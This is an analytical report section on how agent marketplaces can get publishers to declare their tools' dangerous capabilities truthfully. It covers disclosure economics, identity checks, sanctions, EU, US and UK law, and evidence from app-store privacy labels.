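The Model Context Protocol's cautious defaults for blank tool annotations work similarly, because they give publishers of harmless tools a reason to label them. But that reason is weak as long as most client software ignores the destructive label.

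The theory also depends on conditions that marketplaces often don't meet. Grossman rules out lies by assuming that buyers can check the seller's statements at no cost after the sale and that the seller can guarantee them. Without those conditions, a publisher can label a tool that deletes data as read-only and avoid the suspicion that silence would attract. Users can learn something from a publisher's silence only if the marketplace operator also makes false statements risky.

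Milgrom's full-disclosure result assumes that the buyer can detect when the seller is withholding information. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts, and finds that the seller may then report only the most favourable ones. Publishers who write their own listing pages can select facts in the same way. A short form with fixed questions about deletion, credentials and outside recipients prevents this, because the marketplace operator chooses which facts to ask about.

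*How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) lists other conditions, including that firms can disclose without spending money or giving up commercial secrets, and that every firm has relevant information. The second condition is a particular problem for agent builds because, if some publishers don't know what their builds can do, users can't tell whether a silent publisher is hiding something or has never checked.

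Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show how informed firms can hide among ignorant ones. In a simplified version of their model, the harm a build could do is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only a fixed share of publishers know the figure for their own build. Each informed publisher discloses only if the figure is lower than what users would assume from silence:

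| Publishers who know the harm | Harm users expect after silence | Informed publishers who stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 41% |
| 90% | 76 | 24% |
| 100% | 100 | Almost none |

When many publishers stay silent because they don't know how risky their builds are, silence is a weaker sign of danger, since those builds are only average in risk. A publisher that knows its build is dangerous therefore loses less by staying silent. Getting more publishers to test their builds would also put pressure on those that already know of a danger to disclose it.

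### Whether people assume the worst

People may not draw the right conclusion from silence, even when it should be informative. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so receivers had good reason to treat silence as bad news.

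Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough, and senders took advantage of this. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

Marketplace users probably get less useful feedback than players in a repeated game, since someone whose password leaks may never find out which skill leaked it. Reviewers can compare many declarations with test results, so operators shouldn't leave users to infer what a missing answer means. For example, an operator could treat an unanswered question about deletion as a "yes" and apply the conditions it sets for declared deletion tools.

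Under a strict rule, silence can also become a good sign. *No news is good news* (2016) models managers who may be sued over what they fail to disclose. The threat makes them reveal bad news early, so investors interpret silence favourably, and managers with moderately good news stop disclosing it to avoid the cost.

The same effect could occur in a marketplace. If users learn that publishers usually declare dangerous capabilities, a listing with none declared will look safer and attract more users, which raises the reward for concealment. If B rises from 100 to 150 while F stays at 100 and H at 40, the required detection rate rises from 30% to 44%. Checks therefore have to improve as trust in the declarations grows.

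Compensating users can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they discover that the seller withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when damages are higher or detection is more likely, probably because buyers pay a silent seller more when they expect compensation if something is wrong.

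The result may matter little for free skills, which have no price to raise. But a refund guarantee on paid agents could similarly make customers less cautious about what a publisher leaves out. The simple model treats B as fixed, but the penalty may change what users are willing to pay.

### Discounts for publishers who come forward

Some publishers will want to correct a declaration after listing an agent, perhaps because they regret hiding a capability or have only just discovered one. If they face the same ban for reporting the problem as for getting caught, they have little reason to report it.

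*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of letting offenders report themselves. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to find them, and offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

For example, suppose a publisher has hidden a capability and faces a 20% chance of a penalty of 500, or 100 on average. If the penalty for reporting the capability is 95, a publisher who considers only the average would rather report it, and the operator learns about it without a search. The reduced penalty adds little to the temptation to conceal a capability in the first place, because a publisher planning to do so still expects to pay 95 instead of 100.

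A larger discount could encourage publishers to conceal first and confess later. Suppose declaring a capability from the start would earn 40 over a year, while concealing it would earn 100. A publisher who conceals it for six months and then confesses earns 50 in the first half and 20 in the second, which is 30 more than by declaring it from the start. The penalty for confessing must therefore be more than 30 to deter this.

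That penalty would be unfair to a publisher who has only just discovered the capability, and the operator often can't tell such a publisher from one who concealed it. The operator could waive the penalty for corrections made within a few weeks of the listing or update that introduced the capability, when a concealer would have gained little. After that, the penalty could increase with the time the capability was live. The discount should end once the operator has asked about the capability, because a confession then saves the operator little work.

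### Why false statements are easier to prove

Few publishers who intend to steal data will admit it on a disclosure form, but their answers can still help the operator. If a publisher has declared that its weather tool reads no credentials, a reviewer who finds it reading stored passwords only has to show that it does. Without the declaration, the reviewer would have to argue about why the publisher wrote it that way.

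A disclosure rule deters concealment only if the declaration is precise. Grossman contrasts checkable claims, such as the weight of a diamond, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which is too vague to verify easily. The form should also require an explicit "no" for each dangerous capability the agent lacks, since a publisher who leaves a blank can say they overlooked it.

*The Value of Silence* notes that in US contract law, failing to disclose a known defect can amount to saying the defect doesn't exist. An explicit answer is simpler because nobody has to interpret silence.

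In the model, *q* is the chance that the operator both finds the capability and can justify a penalty. Suppose reviewers find 60% of hidden capabilities but can prove harmful intent in only a third of those cases, so *q* is 20%. If they can instead prove a false declaration in 90% of those cases, *q* rises to 54% without any improvement in scanning. At F = 100 and H = 0, that is high enough to make honesty the better choice.

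The comparison is too favourable if the two offences carry different penalties. A false declaration can be an honest mistake, so an operator can fairly hold the listing and require a correction, but can't fairly impose the penalty for theft. If the lower penalty reduced F from 100 to 50, the required detection rate would rise from 50% to 67%, and 54% would no longer be enough. A false answer to a direct follow-up question would justify a higher penalty.

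### Publishers who start again

A ban has little effect on someone who can open a new account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that by 5 February 2026, a security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. An account could publish once it was a week old, and the publisher had to supply only the skill's main file. No marketplace tied publications to a verified identity, so these accounts looked like any other new publishers.

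Reuse further reduces the effort each attempt takes. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that attackers republish the same malicious skills under new names or authors and often upload many at a time. The publisher behind more than half of the confirmed malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* used templates to impersonate well-known brands.

For these publishers, F is little more than the cost of another account. If that cost is 1, B is 100, and the operator catches 90% of attempts, each attempt still earns 9.1 on average. The cost would have to exceed about 11 to make the attempts unprofitable. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have a 65% chance of getting at least one build through.

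Many legitimate publishers have little to lose on the marketplace either. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, only 19 of 2,392 publishers had more than twenty skills. This count understates what some publishers have at stake, because the sample didn't fully cover either marketplace and a company with one listing may have a valuable reputation elsewhere. But removal may not be much of a threat to a hobbyist with one free skill.

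A disclosure rule therefore deters established publishers more than anonymous ones. For new accounts, the operator has to reduce B or raise the cost of entry. It could limit installs of a new publisher's build in the first weeks, which reduces what an attack can earn before someone discovers it. A refundable deposit would raise F, though it would also discourage honest hobbyists. Comparing new submissions with removed ones would increase *q* for copies, but attackers could change the text.

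### Publishers who don't know

A penalty for lying can't change an answer the publisher believes is true. If Wu and colleagues' unchecked labels are roughly right, most incomplete declarations come from publishers who were not trying to conceal anything.

A duty to disclose may discourage publishers from testing their agents for risks. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can pay to learn how risky its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, it can publish a good result and stay silent about a bad one. A mandatory rule requires it to reveal both, so the test is worth less to the firm and fewer firms test.

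Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers the unfavorable information that firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more and so gives consumers more favorable information. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

Other models favour different rules. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Buyers may need the freedom to stay silent, because otherwise they might not look for useful information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that the case for making sellers disclose is weaker if they already know more than buyers before investigating. Publishers usually know more than buyers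 about their own builds, so the argument for a simple duty to disclose is weaker in marketplaces.

The wording of the rule also affects whether publishers check their builds for dangerous capabilities. If the operator punishes only knowing concealment, a publisher who doesn't check can't break the rule. Suppose the operator instead penalises any undeclared dangerous capability, and the publisher thinks there is a 10% chance that the build has one. With B and F at 100, H at 40 and a detection rate of 50%, a publisher whose build has such a capability earns nothing on average by leaving it undeclared and 40 by declaring it. Checking is therefore worth 10% of 40, or 4, and the publisher will check if it costs less than that.

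But penalising every mistake this way is harsh, especially when a capability comes from someone else's code. Requiring a test and penalising publishers who skip it would be better, since the operator can see whether they have supplied the results. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, mandatory disclosure would be desirable, because the disclosure rule could no longer discourage testing.

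They doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. In the United States, for instance, bicycle manufacturers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test flame resistance for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. A marketplace's required tests would have similar gaps. For example, it might require developers to test an email assistant only on a small mailbox.

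Marketplaces have an advantage over those regulators because they can run many of the tests themselves. For a skill or plugin, the operator could show the publisher every capability its software found and ask them to declare, explain or remove each one. This places little burden on a small publisher, and afterwards the publisher can't plausibly claim not to know about the listed capabilities. Software errors would still produce some pointless questions, so the operator should let publishers dispute findings without a penalty.

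For a connector or hosted agent, the operator can't inspect the code and has to ask for the publisher's test records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers in safety-critical fields have a reason to suppress such records unless they are required to document dangers and outsiders scrutinize the documents. The operator should therefore require the results of specified tests, including failures, and repeat a sample of the tests. It should also be more lenient about failures that publishers report and fix than about failures the operator finds. Otherwise, publishers will have a reason to rerun tests until they pass and submit only the last result.

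Strict liability, which makes firms pay for all the harm they cause regardless of how careful they were, is another possible answer. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under this rule, because consumers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. That assumption fails if the publisher is anonymous or can't pay, or if users need a warning to protect themselves, for example by backing up files before an agent edits them.

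### Declaring too much

A publisher can also avoid penalties for omissions by declaring every capability on the form. As Grossman points out, a statement covering every possibility is equivalent to no disclosure.

Higher penalties make it more attractive for publishers to declare a capability without checking for it. Suppose a publisher thinks there is a 10% chance that a build can delete files, and doesn't want to check. With B and F at 100 each and a detection rate of 50%, leaving deletion off the form costs the publisher 10 on average, so it will declare deletion if that reduces its income by less than 10. If the operator raises F to 900, the publisher will declare deletion even if that reduces its income by up to 50.

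Sceptical users would discourage publishers from declaring more than their builds do. In Grossman's model, if a seller says only that a product has one of three quality levels, the buyer assumes the lowest. Users who reasoned the same way would assume that a build does everything in its declaration, so a publisher who declared too much would lose customers to a more precise competitor. Jin and colleagues' experiment tested silence rather than over-declaration, but it suggests that operators shouldn't rely on users to be this sceptical.

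The operator can discourage over-declaration by treating every declared capability as real and applying the review, warning or confirmation it would normally require. But these conditions also apply to publishers who declare truthfully. If they reduce H from 40 to 20, with F at 100, the detection rate needed to deter concealment rises from 30% to 40%.

Disclosure is less work for honest publishers if the form has them state which tool or file uses each capability and why. A publisher with a real need for deletion can name the tool in one line. If the publisher can't name one, and the operator doesn't find one in its comparison either, the operator should remove the entry before listing the build.

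## Publisher identity, sanctions and legal duties

In Guo and colleagues' collection of real malicious skills, one account published 78% of the 247 skills in a cryptocurrency-theft campaign. Banning that account would have removed most of the campaign, but only if its owner couldn't upload the same files under another name.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models a repeated game in which players can change their names at will. Cooperation survives because established players treat newcomers badly at first. A cheat who takes a new name faces this treatment again, but so does every honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does much better when changing names is free and players sometimes make mistakes. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers, but it would keep out those with little to gain from joining. The paper also discusses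 giving each person a single free name that cannot be replaced.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI's identity check comes close to giving each publisher an identity it can't replace. OpenAI accepts plugins only from verified individuals or organisations, and only under a verified name. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual needs an original government-issued identity document and may have to take a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation. A business gives its legal name and address and, if asked, its tax or registration number and proof that the applicant may act for it. OpenAI may compare these details with official registers.

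The directory then displays the verified name. For a connector, OpenAI also makes the publisher place a code on the server's domain to show that the publisher controls the domain. OpenAI's directory is an exception to the claim in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that no marketplace ties publications to a verified identity. A banned publisher could still borrow someone else's document or register a new company, though either takes more effort than opening another email account.

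Anthropic asks for less proof of identity. Publishers must provide verified contact information and a support channel, and verify that they own or control the addresses their software connects to, but they don't need the technical proof of domain ownership that OpenAI requires. Connector publishers also give Anthropic a company name, a website and a primary contact. For plugins, Anthropic checks that the submitter's GitHub account can change the plugin's repository. This stops people from submitting someone else's repository, but a banned publisher can create a new one for free.

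Users could easily misread the word "verified", because operators apply it to different things:

| Label | What the operator has checked | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verified developer identity | The name of the person or business | Whether the build is safe |
| Anthropic's "Verified" connector | The tools, at the time of review | Who the publisher legally is |
| GitHub's marketplace badge | The organisation's domain and email address, and its use of two-factor login | What the code does |

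Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub and a smaller catalogue, SkillsDirectory, rely on a GitHub login, while skills.sh has no login for publishers. They also found that 121 listings on SkillsDirectory and skills.sh depended on seven repositories that someone other than the original publisher could have taken over. They reserved the account names to prevent this. Checking a publisher's identity only at submission is therefore not enough if someone else can later take control of an account the listing depends on.

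### Account age, deposits and vouching

Operators can make it harder to return without asking for a passport, but each alternative also has a cost for honest newcomers:

| Requirement | What a banned publisher needs to return | What an honest newcomer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Patience, or accounts opened in advance | Time before the first release |
| Identity document | Another person's document | Anonymity towards the operator |
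| Refundable deposit | Another deposit | Use of the money, and some risk of losing it unfairly |
| Vouching by an organisation | Another sponsor | Independence from a sponsor |

Account age is the weakest of these. ClawHub's one-week minimum didn't stop the mass uploads of early 2026. A one-year minimum would work better against impulsive attackers, but organised ones could open accounts a year ahead, and honest developers would have to wait too.

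A deposit separates honest from dishonest publishers better than a fee of the same size, because a fee costs both the same amount. Suppose a marketplace holds a $200 deposit for a year. At 5% interest, this costs an honest publisher $10 in lost interest. If the operator wrongly keeps the deposits of 2% of honest publishers, that adds $4 on average. An attacker whom the operator catches 90% of the time loses an average of $180 per account in forfeited deposits.

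Deposits also allow publishers to stay anonymous, provided the operator accepts a suitable form of payment. But $200 is a lot for a student or for someone in a poor country, and the author of one free skill earns nothing from it to offset the deposit. OpenAI, Anthropic and ClawHub don't require a deposit in their published rules. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, dated December 2025, mention possible minor charges for verification and reserve the right to require submission fees later.

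An organisation vouches for a publisher by putting its own standing at risk. Both large directories already have a limited form of this. At OpenAI, an organisation's owners decide which members may submit plugins, and on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans an owner must submit them. If an employee's plugin misleads users, the employer's account is at risk too. A software foundation could do the same for volunteers who don't want to identify themselves to the marketplace. The arrangement deters concealment only if the sponsor has something to lose, such as faster review for its own builds. It also favours developers who have contacts at sponsoring organisations.

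High download counts and ratings can't replace a sponsor, because publishers can inflate them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers on ClawHub did this until malicious skills ranked above legitimate ones.

### What identity checks cost small developers

People have good reasons to publish without their legal names. A developer may fear harassment, have an employer who dislikes side projects, or live under a government that punishes certain software. An operator can know a publisher's identity without displaying it, but must then keep that information safe. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's API exposed the email address behind each user's GitHub account, which neither ClawHub's website nor a GitHub profile shows by default.

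Verification can also fail for legitimate publishers. OpenAI doesn't accept digital identity cards or scans, nobody can manually override a result, and rejected applicants get no further details about the decision. In *Completed verification is not recognized by app review*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer with several approved apps described being locked out of all submissions even though the identity check had succeeded. Such a fault also stops a publisher from releasing a security fix.

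Google is extending identity checks to developers who distribute Android apps outside its own store. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the requirement will expand worldwide in January 2027. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers will have to pay a fee, provide government identification and register their apps with Google before they can share an app even with friends. It also says the change will irrevocably block users' freedom to run what they like. This is an overstatement, because Pogorelec reports that experienced users will have a way around the requirement. The objection is weaker for a directory such as OpenAI's, because a developer can still distribute the same software elsewhere.

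A marketplace could base its identity checks on how much harm a build could do. A skill that formats text, with no scripts and no access to credentials, poses little risk even if its author is unknown. The operator could accept it from a pseudonymous account and require identification only from publishers of builds that delete records, read passwords or send data out. Most hobbyists would then not have to identify themselves, but the operator would have to establish what each build can do before deciding whether to identify its publisher.

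### The sanctions marketplaces state

All three of the directories below prohibit misleading descriptions, but they differ in how directly they attach a penalty:

| Marketplace | Rule on false or hidden information | Stated sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT directory | Publishers must not misrepresent, hide or obscure what the software does during submission | Rejection, removal of the listing, removal from the program |
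| Claude's directory | Publishers guarantee that the information they give is accurate, and descriptions must match the function | Refusal of a version, rejection of the submission, removal from some or all directories |
| ClawHub | Publishers must not mislead users about capabilities, security or installation requirements | Hidden or deleted listings, blocked downloads, revoked access tokens, publishing limits, account bans |

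OpenAI's guidelines make the most explicit connection between publisher conduct and sanctions, warning that "Misrepresentation, hidden behavior, or attempts to game the system" may lead to removal from the program. They don't state how long removal lasts or distinguish a careless omission from a deliberate one.

Anthropic penalizes one kind of concealment through its security scan, which a plugin can fail because it "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". If the plugin has never been published, Anthropic rejects the whole submission. If it is already listed, Anthropic refuses the new version and holds all later ones until a reviewer has cleared the plugin. Being unable to update in the meantime may hurt the publisher more than losing one release. Anthropic can also remove any software for any reason, but its terms don't set a particular penalty for lying.

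ClawHub has the longest list of sanctions. OpenClaw prohibits publishers from creating or rotating accounts to escape a ban, bans repeat or severe offenders, and doesn't promise a warning first when abuse is obvious. It also checks for signs of publisher abuse every day. If these signs reach a set threshold, the publisher can get an automatic warning, and if they remain after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without a person deciding. Automatic enforcement suits mass uploads of near-identical skills better than disputed declarations, where someone has to judge what the publisher knew.

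Loss of promotion could be a milder penalty, but none of the three lists it as a punishment for concealment. The main pages of OpenAI's directory show only the few plugins that OpenAI selects for wider distribution. Users find the rest through search and direct links, so most publishers have no promotion to lose. Claude can suggest any connector in its directory and ranks connectors by use, so a publisher keeps this benefit until Anthropic delists the connector. An operator could stop suggesting a build while it waits for the publisher to explain a mismatch, which would limit the harm without presuming the publisher guilty.

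OpenAI, Anthropic and ClawHub don't appear to publish how many publishers they have sanctioned for false declarations. Counts of malicious skills don't cover what happened to the accounts that published them. Without enforcement figures, publishers have to guess how likely a penalty is, and dishonest ones may underestimate it. Even a yearly count of false declarations found, corrected and punished would help.

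### What the contracts say about liability

The marketplaces' terms place nearly all the legal risk on publishers and users. A publisher who lists software with OpenAI or Anthropic agrees to indemnify the operator against claims that arise from the software. OpenAI limits its total liability to the publisher to $100. Anthropic can remove a listing without liability to the publisher.

Both operators reserve the right to test software at any time, but neither accepts an obligation to monitor it. According to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, OpenAI's users agree to use apps at their own risk.

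A publisher's indemnity is worth only what the publisher can pay. A large software company can cover a claim, but a hobbyist can't, and an attacker using a false name won't pay. Identity checks therefore protect the operator's finances as well as its users.

Publishers also take on duties after listing. OpenAI requires them to report security flaws and breaches promptly, and Anthropic requires them to give outsiders a way to report flaws and to take reasonable care in investigating them. A publisher who learns of a flaw and hides it breaks these terms even if the original declaration was honest.

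### EU duties on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It binds online platforms with users in the EU wherever the operator is based, whereas contracts bind only the parties that accept them. An online platform is a service that stores information for its users and makes it public. The European Commission has designated Apple's App Store and Google Play as very large platforms under the Act, so a public catalogue of agents probably counts as a platform too.

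Article 30 requires a platform to identify traders if consumers can conclude contracts with them there. Before such a trader can offer anything, the platform must obtain:

- a name, address, telephone number and email address;
- a copy of an identity document or an electronic identification;
- payment account details;
- any trade register number;
- a promise to offer only products and services that comply with EU law.

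The platform must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable and complete, for example in official databases. If a trader doesn't correct false information, the platform must suspend the service to that trader.

Many agent marketplaces may fall outside Article 30. Salesforce and Google Cloud sell to businesses, not consumers. A hobbyist who gives away a skill on ClawHub is usually not a trader. OpenAI normally sends shoppers to the seller's own site to buy, so it can argue that the contract isn't concluded in ChatGPT. That argument would be weaker for a marketplace that sells agent subscriptions directly to consumers. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt.

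Other duties apply more widely. If an operator of any size removes or demotes a listing because it is illegal or breaks the marketplace's rules, Article 17 requires the operator to give the publisher specific reasons and disclose any use of automation. OpenAI reserves the right to remove plugins "without notice", but it would still have to explain a removal to publishers in the EU by the time the removal takes effect. Under Article 20, all but small platforms must also let publishers complain free of charge for at least six months, and can't use software alone to decide complaints.

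The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't make a false capability declaration an offence in itself, but a listing that deceives consumers may be illegal under consumer law, and the platform must act once it knows about it. Platforms must also suspend users who frequently provide clearly illegal content. A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Larger platforms must publish yearly reports on their moderation, including how much they removed and why, but they don't have to give a separate figure for false declarations.

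### EU duties on products

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act mainly binds providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and market it under their own name. The publisher of a hosted agent is usually a provider. A text-only skill is probably not an AI system by itself, although it may change how such a system behaves. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

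The heaviest duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were originally due to apply on the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring. A publisher has to check the amended text before relying on either date.

The Act also covers distributors, which supply a system that someone else provides. A distributor must check that a high-risk system has the required conformity mark, declaration and instructions, and must not supply the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. A marketplace that sells a hiring agent might count as a distributor, while one that only links to the publisher's service has a stronger argument that it is just a platform. The check covers documents and doesn't require the marketplace to run the agent.

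Misleading answers to regulators carry fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A false statement on a marketplace's form doesn't trigger this penalty, but repeating it to a regulator who asks could.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Its heaviest duties fall on manufacturers, which include publishers who market a plugin commercially. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties, including secure design and distributors' checks, apply from 11 December 2027.

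The Act applies unevenly to agent builds. It defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a skill made only of prose counts. It covers a remote service if the service is part of a product and the product needs it to work, but it does not cover every standalone connector. Nor does it cover free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The maximum fine for giving regulators misleading information is €5 million or 1% of turnover.

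From 9 December 2026, EU countries must also apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. If a defective product injures a consumer or destroys their personal data, the consumer can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers only products placed on the market after that date and excludes free, non-commercial open-source software. A consumer marketplace can become liable if it presents a product as its own and can't name a responsible supplier within a month of being asked. Such a marketplace has a strong financial reason to know who its publishers are.

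### US law on deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The law applies to most businesses, whether they publish agents or run marketplaces. A company that promises to delete messages within 24 hours but keeps them for a year would be an obvious target for enforcement. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It can order the company to stop, but it can usually seek civil penalties only if the company breaks such an order or a specific rule.

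A marketplace can break the same law by making false claims about its own checks. In 2011, the FTC alleged that Facebook had falsely claimed to certify the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" program. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. Marketplaces therefore have good reason to describe their checks modestly, as Anthropic does for its "Verified" label.

The operator has more protection from claims about what publishers provide. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users lost cryptocurrency through a fraudulent wallet app in Apple's App Store. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims that depended on Apple's decision to carry the app. It didn't bar claims about Apple's own statements that the store was safe,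 but those failed because the users hadn't described the alleged deception in enough detail. The victim of a malicious skill would probably face similar obstacles in suing the marketplace, and would have to find the publisher instead.

### The UK code for app stores

The UK government's *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers*, first published in December 2022, comes closest to describing pre-release review. Under the code, operators should publish their security and privacy requirements, run security checks before approving apps and updates, and explain rejections to developers. They should also show users what permissions an app needs and how it handles their data. Operators should remove an app within 48 hours of confirming that it is clearly malicious, and consider reviewing the developer's other apps.

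The code is voluntary, so an operator faces no fine for ignoring it. It doesn't mention agents. A catalogue of installable plugins closely resembles an app store, but the code is harder to apply to a directory of remote connectors, because the operator can't inspect their software.

The only penalty under the code for a false declaration is rejection or removal. But one that misleads consumers may also break the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the UK's competition regulator fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

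### Duties to review and duties to act on notice

A duty to review requires an operator to look for problems before anyone complains. A duty to act on notice begins only when the operator learns of a particular one. Most of the binding law on platforms is of the second kind:

| Rules | Must the operator review builds? | What happens after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | No general duty to monitor | The operator can become liable if it knows of illegal content and doesn't act quickly |
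| AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act | Only if it counts as a distributor, and then mainly documents | A distributor must stop supplying a product it believes breaks the rules |
| US federal law | No general duty | Section 230 often still protects it |
| UK code | Yes, but the code is voluntary | Removal of clearly malicious apps within 48 hours |

Rules that make operators liable only for illegal content they know about can discourage them from looking for it. An operator that never examines its catalogue has to deal only with the problems that users report. If it reads every skill, it learns about many more problems and may be liable for any illegal skill it leaves up. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act reduces this problem, because an operator doesn't lose its liability protection merely by investigating voluntarily and in good faith, though it still has to act on what it finds.

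A scanner's flag probably doesn't give an operator knowledge in this sense, particularly when most flags are false alarms. Few of ClawHub's "suspicious" labels establish that anything illegal is present. A reviewer's written finding that a skill steals passwords would be much more likely to count. An operator worried about liability might be tempted to scan widely but avoid reading the results. A firm deadline for examining serious flags would remove most of the benefit of leaving them unread.

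American courts once gave online services an even stronger reason not to review content. In 1991, a court found that the online service CompuServe wasn't responsible for defamatory material it hadn't reviewed. Four years later, another court held Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, in part to reverse the Prodigy decision. The law lets operators review content without becoming liable for everything they miss, but it also protects operators that don't review content.

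Making operators fully liable for every harmful build would encourage them to look for problems, but also to drop publishers who can't pay compensation, including most hobbyists. A narrower rule would protect an operator from liability if it identifies the publishers of dangerous builds, carries out the checks it advertises and acts on serious findings by a fixed deadline. An operator that skipped those steps would lose this protection, so it would gain nothing by not looking for problems.

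## What earlier app stores show about self-declared information

Apple, Google and Amazon asked publishers to describe their own apps before the current agent marketplaces existed, and researchers have compared many of those descriptions with what the apps did. Most of this research dates from 2020 to 2024 and covers only the data an app collects, which is one part of an agent build's declaration. It still gives a good idea of how publishers answer when a store mostly accepts their answers without checking them.

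### How often privacy labels were wrong

Since December 2020, Apple has shown a privacy label on each app's page. The developer fills it in by choosing from 32 kinds of data, such as precise location, and six purposes, such as advertising. Apple said it had not verified the answers.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, tested the labels by running apps on iPhones and recording what data left the phone, where it went and probably why. Software operated each app for three minutes. Of the 5,102 apps that ran successfully, 3,423 (67%) had a label that didn't match their behaviour. Some had more than one kind of mismatch:

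- **Missing data:** 3,281 apps sent data that the label didn't mention.
- **Wrong purpose:** 1,628 apps declared the data but gave the wrong reason for collecting it.
- **Incomplete purpose:** 677 apps gave some of the reasons and left out others.

The 67% isn't a rate for the whole App Store, because the researchers started with 366,685 apps and favoured those that used sensitive phone functions or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies. But when four students checked 81 apps by hand, they found 122 mismatches, and the software caught only about 61% of them, partly because it couldn't get past many login screens. About 89% of the mismatches the software reported were real.

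Google introduced a similar form, Data Safety, in April 2022. *See No Evil* (Stopper and Caltrider, 2023), a Mozilla Foundation study, reviewed the labels of the 20 most popular paid apps and the 20 most popular free ones. Mozilla judged nearly 80% of the labels false or misleading. According to MediaPost's *Mozilla Finds Contradictions Between Google Play Store Data Safety Labels, Privacy Policies*, only six apps received the grade "OK", and 15 needed improvement, including Gmail, WhatsApp and Instagram. The Record reported that Google replied that it requires developers to correct inaccurate information.

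Mozilla compared each label with the app's privacy policy but did not look at the data the app sent. If the two documents disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. If they agree, both may still be wrong. Xiao and colleagues found 3,281 apps that left data off their Apple labels, and 2,346 of them (72%) had a privacy policy that omitted the same data. The exact share depends on which apps they chose to run, but a reviewer who only compared the two documents would have passed all 2,346. An agent marketplace that checked listings only against privacy policies would miss the same kind of omission.

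More recent work still finds the problem widespread. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 apps listed in both stores, 60% of which declared different practices to Apple and Google. Some of those discrepancies may reflect real differences in behavior, since the two versions of an app can contain different code. The paper also cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps that found 81% misrepresented their data practices. According to *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), earlier research on Google's labels found that developers declared too much as well as too little.

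### Why developers got them wrong

None of these studies measured what share of the errors was deliberate. Xiao and colleagues' evidence suggests that the errors came mainly from code the developers hadn't written. Most apps contain ready-made components from other companies, for advertising or counting users, and Apple holds the developer responsible for declaring what those components collect. Outside companies received 97% of the undeclared data in games and 81% in education apps.

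Some component makers publish guides to help developers fill in the label. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 of these guides against network traffic and found that nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was too vague to be useful. Flurry, an analytics component, was collecting precise location from 76 apps, but its guide didn't mention this, so a developer who followed the guide would have published a false label.

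Other developers had no such excuse. OneSignal, a component for sending notifications, receives the user information that the developer's own code passes to it. A trade union's app sent it members' social security numbers without declaring this. In another 347 cases, developers said that data supported the app's functions when it was used for advertising. Xiao and colleagues suspect that some of them meant to deceive, because users more readily accept data use that supports an app's functions, but network traffic doesn't show what a developer intended.

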